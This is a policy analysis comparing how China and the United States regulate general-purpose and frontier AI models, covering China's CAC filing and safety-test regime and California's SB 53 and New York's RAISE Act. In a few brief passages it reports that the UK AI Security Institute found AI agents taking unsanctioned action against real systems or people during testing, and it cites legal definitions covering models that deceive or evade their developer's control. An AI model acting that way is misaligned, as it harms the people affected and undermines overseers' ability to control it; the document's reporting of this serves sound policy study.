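# How United States and Chinese AI regulation differ in their focus on general-purpose AI systems

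## What AI rules can apply to, and who makes them in each country

The most capable AI models come mostly from the United States and China, and both countries have rules that affect them, but the rules apply at different points. In China, binding requirements apply mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public or puts AI to a particular use. In the United States, some states have passed laws for companies that train the largest models, regardless of what those companies later sell. The US federal government has no such law. It relies on voluntary review of new models, company pledges, and powers it holds for other reasons, such as export controls.

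China's rules on generative AI services do not cover a company that trains a very powerful model but lets only its own engineers use it, because the company offers no service to outsiders. California's law on large models can apply to that company from the moment training starts. A start-up with a modest public chatbot has to deal with the regulator before launch in China, but it trains no model large enough for California's law to apply.

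### General-purpose AI and frontier models

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *General-purpose AI models*, contrasts it with a model trained for one narrow job, such as spotting faulty components on a production line. A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text without a particular job in mind, and can then draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question.

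The regulatory term "general-purpose AI" comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rules outside the United States and China. The definition in *Article 3* of the Act, on the European Commission's website, has two core conditions. The model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and others must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition lists training on large amounts of data without human labels as a typical feature, and it excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not reached the market.

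The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. Under Recital 97, part of the European Union's explanatory preamble to the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT was a system that OpenAI built on it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That works as a description but makes an awkward legal test, because the frontier keeps moving and capability has no single measure. Lawmakers have used different substitutes:

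- California's law of 2025, SB 53, counts arithmetic. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, summarises the definition: a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A foundation model, in turn, is one that learned from a broad data set, has generality of output as a design aim, and adapts to many distinctive tasks.
- The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, leaves the line to the director of the National Security Agency, who draws it from classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
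- The European Commission ties the Act's strictest tier to the most advanced models at any given point in time, and to others with an equivalent impact.

The tests can give different results for the same model. A developer that finds a way to train with less computing power might stay under California's threshold with a model whose hacking skills would put it over the federal one. California's test is the easiest for a company to apply, since the company can check its own training records.

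### Why rules for particular uses fit badly

A rule for a particular use starts from a purpose, as the first draft of the EU AI Act did in 2021. According to Brookings in *Regulating general-purpose AI*, the Commission at first treated AI mainly as a product with an intended purpose. The Act takes that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is easy for the fault detector on the production line, because the maker writes down what the detector is for and a regulator checks whether it does that safely.

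The maker of a language model cannot state its purpose in advance, because customers choose the purposes later, in thousands of separate products. If duties apply only once there is a purpose, they fall on the small firm that builds the product, which had no part in the training and cannot change it. European civil society groups made this complaint while the Act was under negotiation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how its popularity surprised EU legislators. Across 2022 and 2023, the Council and then the Parliament widened the draft to cover general-purpose models directly.

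Schwab and colleagues also point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. They have in mind capabilities such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. A health regulator who examines a tool for summarising patient notes has no reason to check whether the underlying model can break into a computer network.

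Schwab and colleagues describe the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer of their own can achieve more by regulating how people deploy AI than by regulating models. This argument about leverage carries less weight for the United States and China, which host frontier developers and can regulate either models or their deployment.

### Four regulatory targets

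A regulatory target is what a rule applies to. *Regulate or Compete?*, from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, distinguishes four targets with an example: GPT-4 is the model, OpenAI is the developer, ChatGPT is the application, and writing an essay is the use. Most Chinese rules use the term "service" for an application that a company offers to users.

Rules can apply to the model itself. The EU, for example, requires providers of models in its top tier to evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents. A regulator with this kind of rule can learn what a model is able to do, whichever product uses it, but can only guess what people will do with it.

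Some rules apply to the **developer**. SB 53 covers companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to, and it adds duties for those with large revenues. The overseer examines the company's safety procedures, its incidents and what its employees report. Such a rule can matter before a model has any customers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. A rule that applies only after public launch would have come too late for those events. But an overseer of developers depends heavily on what the companies choose to record and disclose.

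China's July 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services that offer people in China AI-generated content, such as text, pictures, sound or video. They exclude research and development, and business applications that do not serve the public directly, according to *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. The regulator sees the product much as users do and can test what it will and will not produce. It also asks about training data, but only because a provider wants to launch a service.

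Rules can apply to the **use or sector**. A medical regulator can review AI that reads scans, and it is well placed to judge how an error would affect a patient. But it learns little about what the same model can do elsewhere. Rules on use also tend to be enforced late, because regulators have to wait for harm. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

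Laws combine these targets. SB 53 places duties on developers, but whether it applies depends on how much compute was used to train a model.

### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

Both countries have several layers of AI rules, and some layers are much more binding than others. A document with an official title and a long list of safety measures may bind every company in the country or none of them.

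| Whom it binds | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies nationwide | National laws; below them, measures from ministries | Acts of Congress; agency rules that rest on them |
| Companies under a local authority | Local rules, void where they contradict national ones | State laws, unless Congress overrides them |
| Government bodies | Five-year plans | Executive orders |
| Companies, where a law or regulator requires it | National standards | Federal technical standards |
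| Nobody | Safety frameworks | Voluntary commitments |

**China** has no comprehensive AI law, but some general laws passed by its legislature, the National People's Congress, apply to AI. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, has restricted automated decision-making since November 2021, as Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*. The rules written specifically for AI are ministerial measures, which rank below laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI, takes the lead in writing them. Its measures bind companies just as laws do, so the lack of a comprehensive AI law matters less than it might seem.

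The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, singled out three sets of Chinese rules as the most concrete: one on recommendation algorithms in 2021, one on synthetic media in 2022, and the generative AI rules, then a draft, in 2023. Control of information was a central goal of all three. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes how regulation moved beyond a narrow focus on deepfakes after language models had proved useful for far more than synthetic images. Chinese regulation therefore first treated general-purpose models as producers of content for the public, and the scope of the 2023 measures still reflects that.

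National standards rank below the measures. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, writes the ones for AI safety. Some Chinese standards are mandatory and others only recommended, though a recommended standard gains force when the CAC relies on it to judge a service. TC260 also writes frameworks, which list risks and suggest responses that companies are not required to follow.

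Accounts differ on how centralised AI rulemaking is in China. Jernite and colleagues stress that national law voids contrary local rules, and that fragmentation is less of an issue than in the United States. Wu (2025), a legal scholar, finds that local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, and sees both countries drifting towards a fragmentary approach in which the technology industry helps to regulate itself. Both accounts can be right, because Chinese cities can experiment as long as they don't contradict national rules.

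China has not passed one general AI law. One reason, according to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, is that AI is developing so quickly that a hurried statute might fall behind and have little effect. Broad wording is one way to avoid this problem, but White & Case, a law firm that tracks AI regulation, notes that it leaves businesses unable to tell how regulators will later interpret their duties.

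**The United States** has no comprehensive federal AI statute either. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes a combination of sector rules, executive orders and voluntary guidelines. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills. The same month, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but that progress would probably be slow. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive November's midterm elections, although the elections could bring a federal standard.

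In the meantime, presidents have acted by executive order. An order instructs federal agencies, and it can compel a company only through a power that Congress has already granted. President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national security. Under that act, it called on developers of potentially dangerous large models to report on their training, security and test results. Brookings warned in 2024 that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen", and it is no longer in force. President Trump's order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review and states that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

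Agencies can also exert pressure by buying software, prosecuting computer crime and restricting exports. Jernite and colleagues argue that because so few American companies provide access to leading models, a procurement rule or national-security designation against one or two of them can affect the whole industry, as disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2026. This power is considerable, but it is a poor substitute for a safety rule because a company cannot know in advance what a contract dispute will require of it.

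States have acted on AI where Congress has not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses measures on frontier AI from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that their core elements are inspiring a possible federal bill. Congress could override such laws by statute, but a president could not do so by executive order alone.

Voluntary commitments are the weakest layer. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted a set from the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. The commitments themselves carried no legal penalty for a company that failed to meet them.

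### The comparison as it stood in late 2024

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, by Oliver Guest and Kevin Wei, compares the two countries' approaches to general-purpose AI. RAND, an American research organisation, published it in December 2024. Guest and Wei found that the countries differ in the focus of their domestic regulation, its key principles, and their approach to international governance. They made the comparison because the two governments might need to cooperate on risks to global safety and security, and understanding the differences better might help.

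The focus of American regulation looked different in August 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. The order's initial reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model was known to have reached that level when Brookings wrote about it earlier that year. Otherwise, according to an August 2024 commentary in Project Syndicate, American governance was spread across sectors and aimed at specific harms, partly because the Constitution limits what the federal government can regulate. China already had its measures on public generative AI services.

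Since then, the binding American rules for large models have moved from the federal government to the states. The federal reporting requirement ended when Biden's order was revoked. In September 2025, California wrote the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, into state law. The White House addressed frontier models again in June 2026, but with a review that is voluntary for developers.

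## China's checks on generative AI offered to the public

China's system still centres on its measures for public generative AI services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The CAC issued them with six other central regulators, according to *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (Library of Congress, 2023). The six included the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology, so bodies that promote Chinese industry helped make the rules.

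### Which services the measures cover

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English translation in AGORA) limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. For example, a bank whose analysts summarise reports with a language model has no duties under the measures, but it becomes a provider if it puts the same model into its customer app.

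The measures apply regardless of a model's size or capability. They define generative AI technology as models that can generate content, which includes a small cartoon generator as well as the country's largest language model. A company also counts as a provider if it offers its service through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures, such as blocking it.

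Every provider must use data and models from lawful sources, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Article 17 adds a heavier duty for providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", who must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

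The CAC had already used the phrase in a 2018 rule for forums, blogs, chat groups and live streams, where people can spread opinions or organise. The measures do not define it, and it fits chatbots less well because each user talks to the machine alone. The authorities read it broadly, though. Xinhua's *CAC Publishes Recent Typical Enforcement Cases in Cybersecurity and Other Fields* (2026) includes the case of a company in Jiangsu province whose two websites relayed users' questions to several large models. The local office found that the company should have carried out a security assessment. If a plain question-and-answer site needs an assessment, most public chatbots probably do too.

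In July 2026 the CAC proposed adding the same trigger to a revised regulation on all internet information services, according to *Draft of New Management Measures Covering Online AI and Protection of Minors* (CCTV News, 2026). The draft also has a section on AI services, with duties to manage and label generated content. Such a regulation ranks above ministerial measures, so the assessment duty would gain a firmer legal basis if the draft passes.

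### How the final text narrowed the draft

The CAC published a draft for comment in April 2023, three months before the final version. The draft mentioned developing generative AI products as well as using them, which left laboratories unsure whether they had duties before they offered anything. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that the final text emphasizes services to the public and excludes research and internal use.

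The final text also narrowed the security assessment requirement. The draft required an assessment for every generative AI service before it opened to the public. The final text requires one only for services that meet the Article 17 trigger, although the broad reading of that trigger has reversed much of the narrowing.

The rule on training data changed the most between the draft and the final text. The draft made providers guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. No company could honestly guarantee that about billions of web pages, many of which contradict one another. Article 7 of the final text instead requires "effective measures" to increase those qualities. This weaker duty may be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a company filters its data and trains the people who label examples for the model. The final text kept the stricter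 requirements that data come from lawful sources, not infringe intellectual property and, where it contains personal information, generally be used with people's consent.

The draft also set its own fines of up to 100,000 yuan, which the final text dropped. Article 21 instead refers regulators to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If none of those penalties applies, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make the correction or the case is serious.

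### How a company files a service

A company that trains its own model and opens a chatbot to the public has two filings to make. Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*, explains both. The algorithm filing is an online procedure with a self-assessment, due within ten working days of the start of the service. The filing of the generative AI service itself comes before launch and involves much more work. Article 17 names only the algorithm filing, but the authorities base the service filing on the same article. In Guangzhou it goes as follows:

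1. The company reports to the CAC's office in its province and gets a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents. They include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its annotators followed, its blocked keywords and its test questions. The company also describes its training data and how its algorithm works.
3. It submits the documents together with test accounts, some with its additional content controls and some without them.
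4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model, and submits again.
5. The provincial office sends a successful application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical review. If the service passes, it receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to file again.

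National authorities make the final decision, although the company deals mostly with provincial ones. The guide gives no deadline for the provincial or the national review, so a company cannot use it to work out a launch date.

The safety assessment report follows a format from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), published in February 2024 and translated by CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. The provider records, with evidence, whether the service conforms to each provision. It can do this itself or hire an outside assessor. A report prepared in-house needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment, and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. If the overall result is "partially met", the company explains what is missing and how it plans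 to fix it. TC260-003 does not state whether such a result blocks the filing.

An application that directly calls an already filed model only needs to be registered. For example, a travel company whose booking assistant calls a filed model can register the assistant with the local CAC office, and the Guangzhou guide exempts it from the safety assessment report. If the company trained its own model for the assistant, it would have to file. In either case, the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing (September to October 2026)* (2026) requires the product to prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

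### What the safety test measures

Since November 1, 2025, the checks have been based mainly on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on TC260-003. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
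|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Failure in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

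The provider writes a bank of questions that might draw out these risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Two further banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. The reference method in the standard has these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
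|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by having its model refuse every sensitive question. The test questions must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary martyrs, among other subjects. A chatbot therefore has to discuss Chinese politics while avoiding the first group of risks.

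A provider may not train on a source if more than 5% of the source's material is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free of such material. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, with a threshold of 98%.

The test is less strict than the 90% pass mark suggests, because the mark applies to the question bank as a whole and not to each risk. A risk with the minimum of 20 questions makes up only 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a model could fail all 20 and still pass. The provider also writes the questions. The authorities run their own tests during filing, which may catch a company that wrote easy questions, but the Guangzhou guide does not describe the questions they use. CSET's introduction to the translation says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are when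 Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Where dangerous capabilities come in

Almost every item in the test concerns content, meaning the words and images a user might see. GB/T 45654-2025 has no test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to write working malware.

A question about bomb-making might fall under several of the 31 risks, such as terrorism, national security or harm to health, and a careful provider would include it. But the test would show only whether the model refuses that question in that wording. It would not measure the model's knowledge of the subject or how much it could help a user who gets past the refusal. A 90% pass mark, which might be tolerable for insults, is also too low for such questions, because one correct answer in ten about a nerve agent could be enough for an attacker.

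The standard's security items require providers to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to watch for attacks made through the model's inputs. Providers must also keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve users. These items protect the model from attackers, but the standard has little beyond the content test to protect people from the model.

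In 2024, TC260-003 had gone slightly further. Its general provisions called for attention to long-term risks and caution towards AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. They also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. The passage set no test, so a provider could comply by promising to be careful, but it did include these dangers in a document that companies had to work through when they filed. GB/T 45654-2025 omits the passage, and TC260 leaves such risks to its voluntary AI Safety Governance Frameworks.

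GB/T 45654-2025 also omits the 2024 rule in TC260-003 that required a company building on somebody else's foundation model to choose one that had been through filing. The new standard only recommends disclosing which foundation model a service uses. In practice, much of the old rule still applies through the registration procedure, because an application can take this lighter route only if it calls a filed model.

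### How many services have gone through

The CAC publishes running totals, now every two months. The number of filed services has more than tripled since April 2025.

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

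Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the February totals, and the totals for the end of 2025 are derived from the additions it lists. The June figures come from TMTPost's *CAC: 988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026), and the August figures come from Yicai's *CAC: 124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026). The October totals come from the CAC's announcement.

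Registrations are now growing faster than filings. The authorities added 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February 2026, and 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October. This means more and more new products run on a model that the authorities have already reviewed.

The totals count services, so they are a poor guide to how many general-purpose models China has. The additions in September and October, for example, included three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship. The announcements also list only services that completed the procedure and omit how many companies applied, gave up or are still waiting.

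### How the rules reach the model behind the service

China regulates general-purpose models quite intrusively, but only once somebody wants to offer the public a service built on them.

The checks begin with training. Article 7 of the measures covers pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from its main body of data, and Article 8 covers the labelling of data during development. Inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. The safety test's 90% pass mark applies to the model's original output, before any other software has processed it, so a company can't pass simply by adding a good filter to a bad model. Officials can also see something close to that output through the test accounts without extra controls.

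Once a model has been through filing, other companies can build on it through registration, which requires much less paperwork. This gives developers a commercial reason to file, and it means a check on one widely used model can improve hundreds of applications. The filing number works rather like a licence for the model's public use.

These checks begin only when a company prepares to offer a service to the public. Before then, it can train a model of any size without a filing, and officials first examine the model after the company has made the expensive decisions.

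The checks are also weaker for later versions of a service. Under GB/T 45654-2025, the provider organises a new assessment in-house after an important update. Article 17 also requires companies to modify their filings when necessary. But in September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one of more than a thousand filed services. AI companies update their models far more often than that. Some updates may appear as new filings, and others may be too small to matter, but the figure suggests that most changes to a service depend on the company's own judgement.

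### Whether the system protects the public

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in 2024 that rules like these give the Chinese public little protection and work mainly as a signal of support for the industry. Several parts of the measures support her argument. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage companies to develop applications, chips and algorithms and to share computing resources. The regulators also removed the draft's fines and its most demanding data requirement within three months. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, so companies that take the test helped to write it. Their involvement is weaker evidence, though, because standards bodies everywhere rely on industry for technical knowledge.

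Market entry poses a problem for her argument, because a public chatbot needs approval from two levels of government before launch, which is a real burden for a start-up. Private companies also enforce licensing. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services (Xie and Zhao, *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*, 2023). The store told developers that they lacked the licences to operate in China, and cited the earlier rules on synthetic media.

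Apple's AI features show how long the wait can be. Apple introduced them in the United States in October 2024. In China, a CAC notice listed the service for iPhones in July 2026, and Shanghai's regulator added tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). Apple planned its first consumer release there for December. The filing system does not explain the whole delay, because months passed even after the iPhone entry and Apple may have had other reasons to wait. But requiring a new entry for the same features on a laptop suggests that the system does more than encourage the industry.

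Refusals would be better evidence than delays, but there is little information about them. Under the Guangzhou procedure, an application can fail at either level, and officials can require a company to adjust its model before it tries again. Without figures for failed applications, outsiders can't tell whether the test blocks bad services or mostly teaches companies how to complete the application.

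Chinese regulators actively enforce the rules after launch. *More Than 14,000 AI Products and 26,000 Accounts Dealt With* (Cui, 2026) reports on the first stage of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI applications that began in April 2026. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. The number of products is almost nine times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of June. Not all of those products needed to file, and "acted against" may cover anything from a correction to a shutdown. Still, the gap suggests that a great deal of Chinese AI reaches the public without filing or registration.

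Penalties can be light. Regulators warned the Jiangsu company over the two relay websites and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline the people responsible. They also took down a Sichuan company's chat and image mini-program, an app that runs inside WeChat, because it had not labelled its output or met the security assessment requirements. Neither company was fined in these cases. The other eight cases that Xinhua lists were all about cybersecurity or personal data, and six of them ended in fines. A company considering skipping the assessment might reasonably fear a takedown more than a fine.

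Zhang is right about the penalties, and right that the state used the measures to reassure the industry. But "little protection" is too sweeping, at least by 2026. Users have a channel for complaints, and under the standard they can opt out of having their conversations used for training in about four clicks. The model behind a filed chatbot has been tested for discrimination, defamation and false medical information, even if the company wrote many of the questions. The strongest controls, however, protect the state's power over public speech and do little for users. The filing system also offers the public almost no protection against a model that could help somebody break into a hospital's network, because the standard doesn't test for that ability.

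## American state laws for the largest models

California's and New York's laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a total known as training compute. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report serious incidents. Unlike the CAC, neither state tests models before launch.

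### The threshold before SB 53

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order defined the models it covered by capability. As Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a model counted if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Capability is hard to know before training, so the order used a count of operations as an initial test, which officials could update.

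Developers of models above the threshold had to send the Commerce Department reports that included the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require them to do any red-teaming. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to go much further with SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in compute, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. According to CSIS, the bill would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that run computing clusters, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Cluster operators would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off any resources training an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection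 Committee.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its threshold, arguing that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but omits the shutdown requirement, the duties for computing clusters and the compulsory audits. AI companies' opposition to SB 1047's heavier duties probably explains the different outcomes better than the veto message does.

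After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 follows the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed an earlier draft of the bill, called its approach "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, distinguishes two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the serious duties apply only to large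 frontier developers.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be that a frontier model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
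- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, poses no catastrophic risk in this sense.

**Safety frameworks.** A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. It must also comply with its own framework, so breaking a commitment that used to be voluntary can now lead to a penalty. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk.

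This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to stop training at a specific warning sign is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate measures." Public criticism may discourage vague frameworks, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would do so.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. The report gives basic product information, such as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years.

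**Internal use.** A transparency report is due only when a third party gets access to the model. For models that stay inside the company, the framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers also send confidential summaries of any assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. Officials can therefore learn something about a model before its release, which the Chinese filing system does not allow, but they see only the company's own account.

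A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so SB 53 does not require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service has stolen its best model if nobody is hurt. Deception by a model counts even without injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the nineteen events that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026 would probably not meet this definition.

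California bars frontier developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Engineers on other teams who notice a problem have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

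**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

Many leading companies published safety frameworks before California required them. The legislature acknowledged this, but found that not all developers reported enough. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, supports that finding. It reports that only three of seven firms disclosed substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SB 53 should bring the most improvement at the other four, if they are large enough for it to apply. The confidential part of the system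 will be harder to judge, and the state's first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until 2027.

### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including its definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk. The two laws differ mainly in how the state supervises companies.

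| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same |
| Overseer | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
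| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Unlike China's filing, the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. Developers share the cost of the new office, so its budget does not depend entirely on the legislature. The office can also write rules. If it uses that power well, New York could have the more demanding law, even though the two texts are so similar.

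The law's clearest weakness is its lack of whistleblower protections. They were in the original bill, and CSIS calls their removal a missed opportunity, since they cost little and give early warning. A 72-hour reporting deadline is of limited use if the company never admits an incident and its staff are afraid to tell anyone.

Both laws lost their requirement for outside evaluation during negotiations. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026, and a Michigan bill at an earlier stage also includes it. A Massachusetts bill follows California in letting developers choose whether to have an outside evaluation.

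### Working out which models cross the line

A company can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers, using a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

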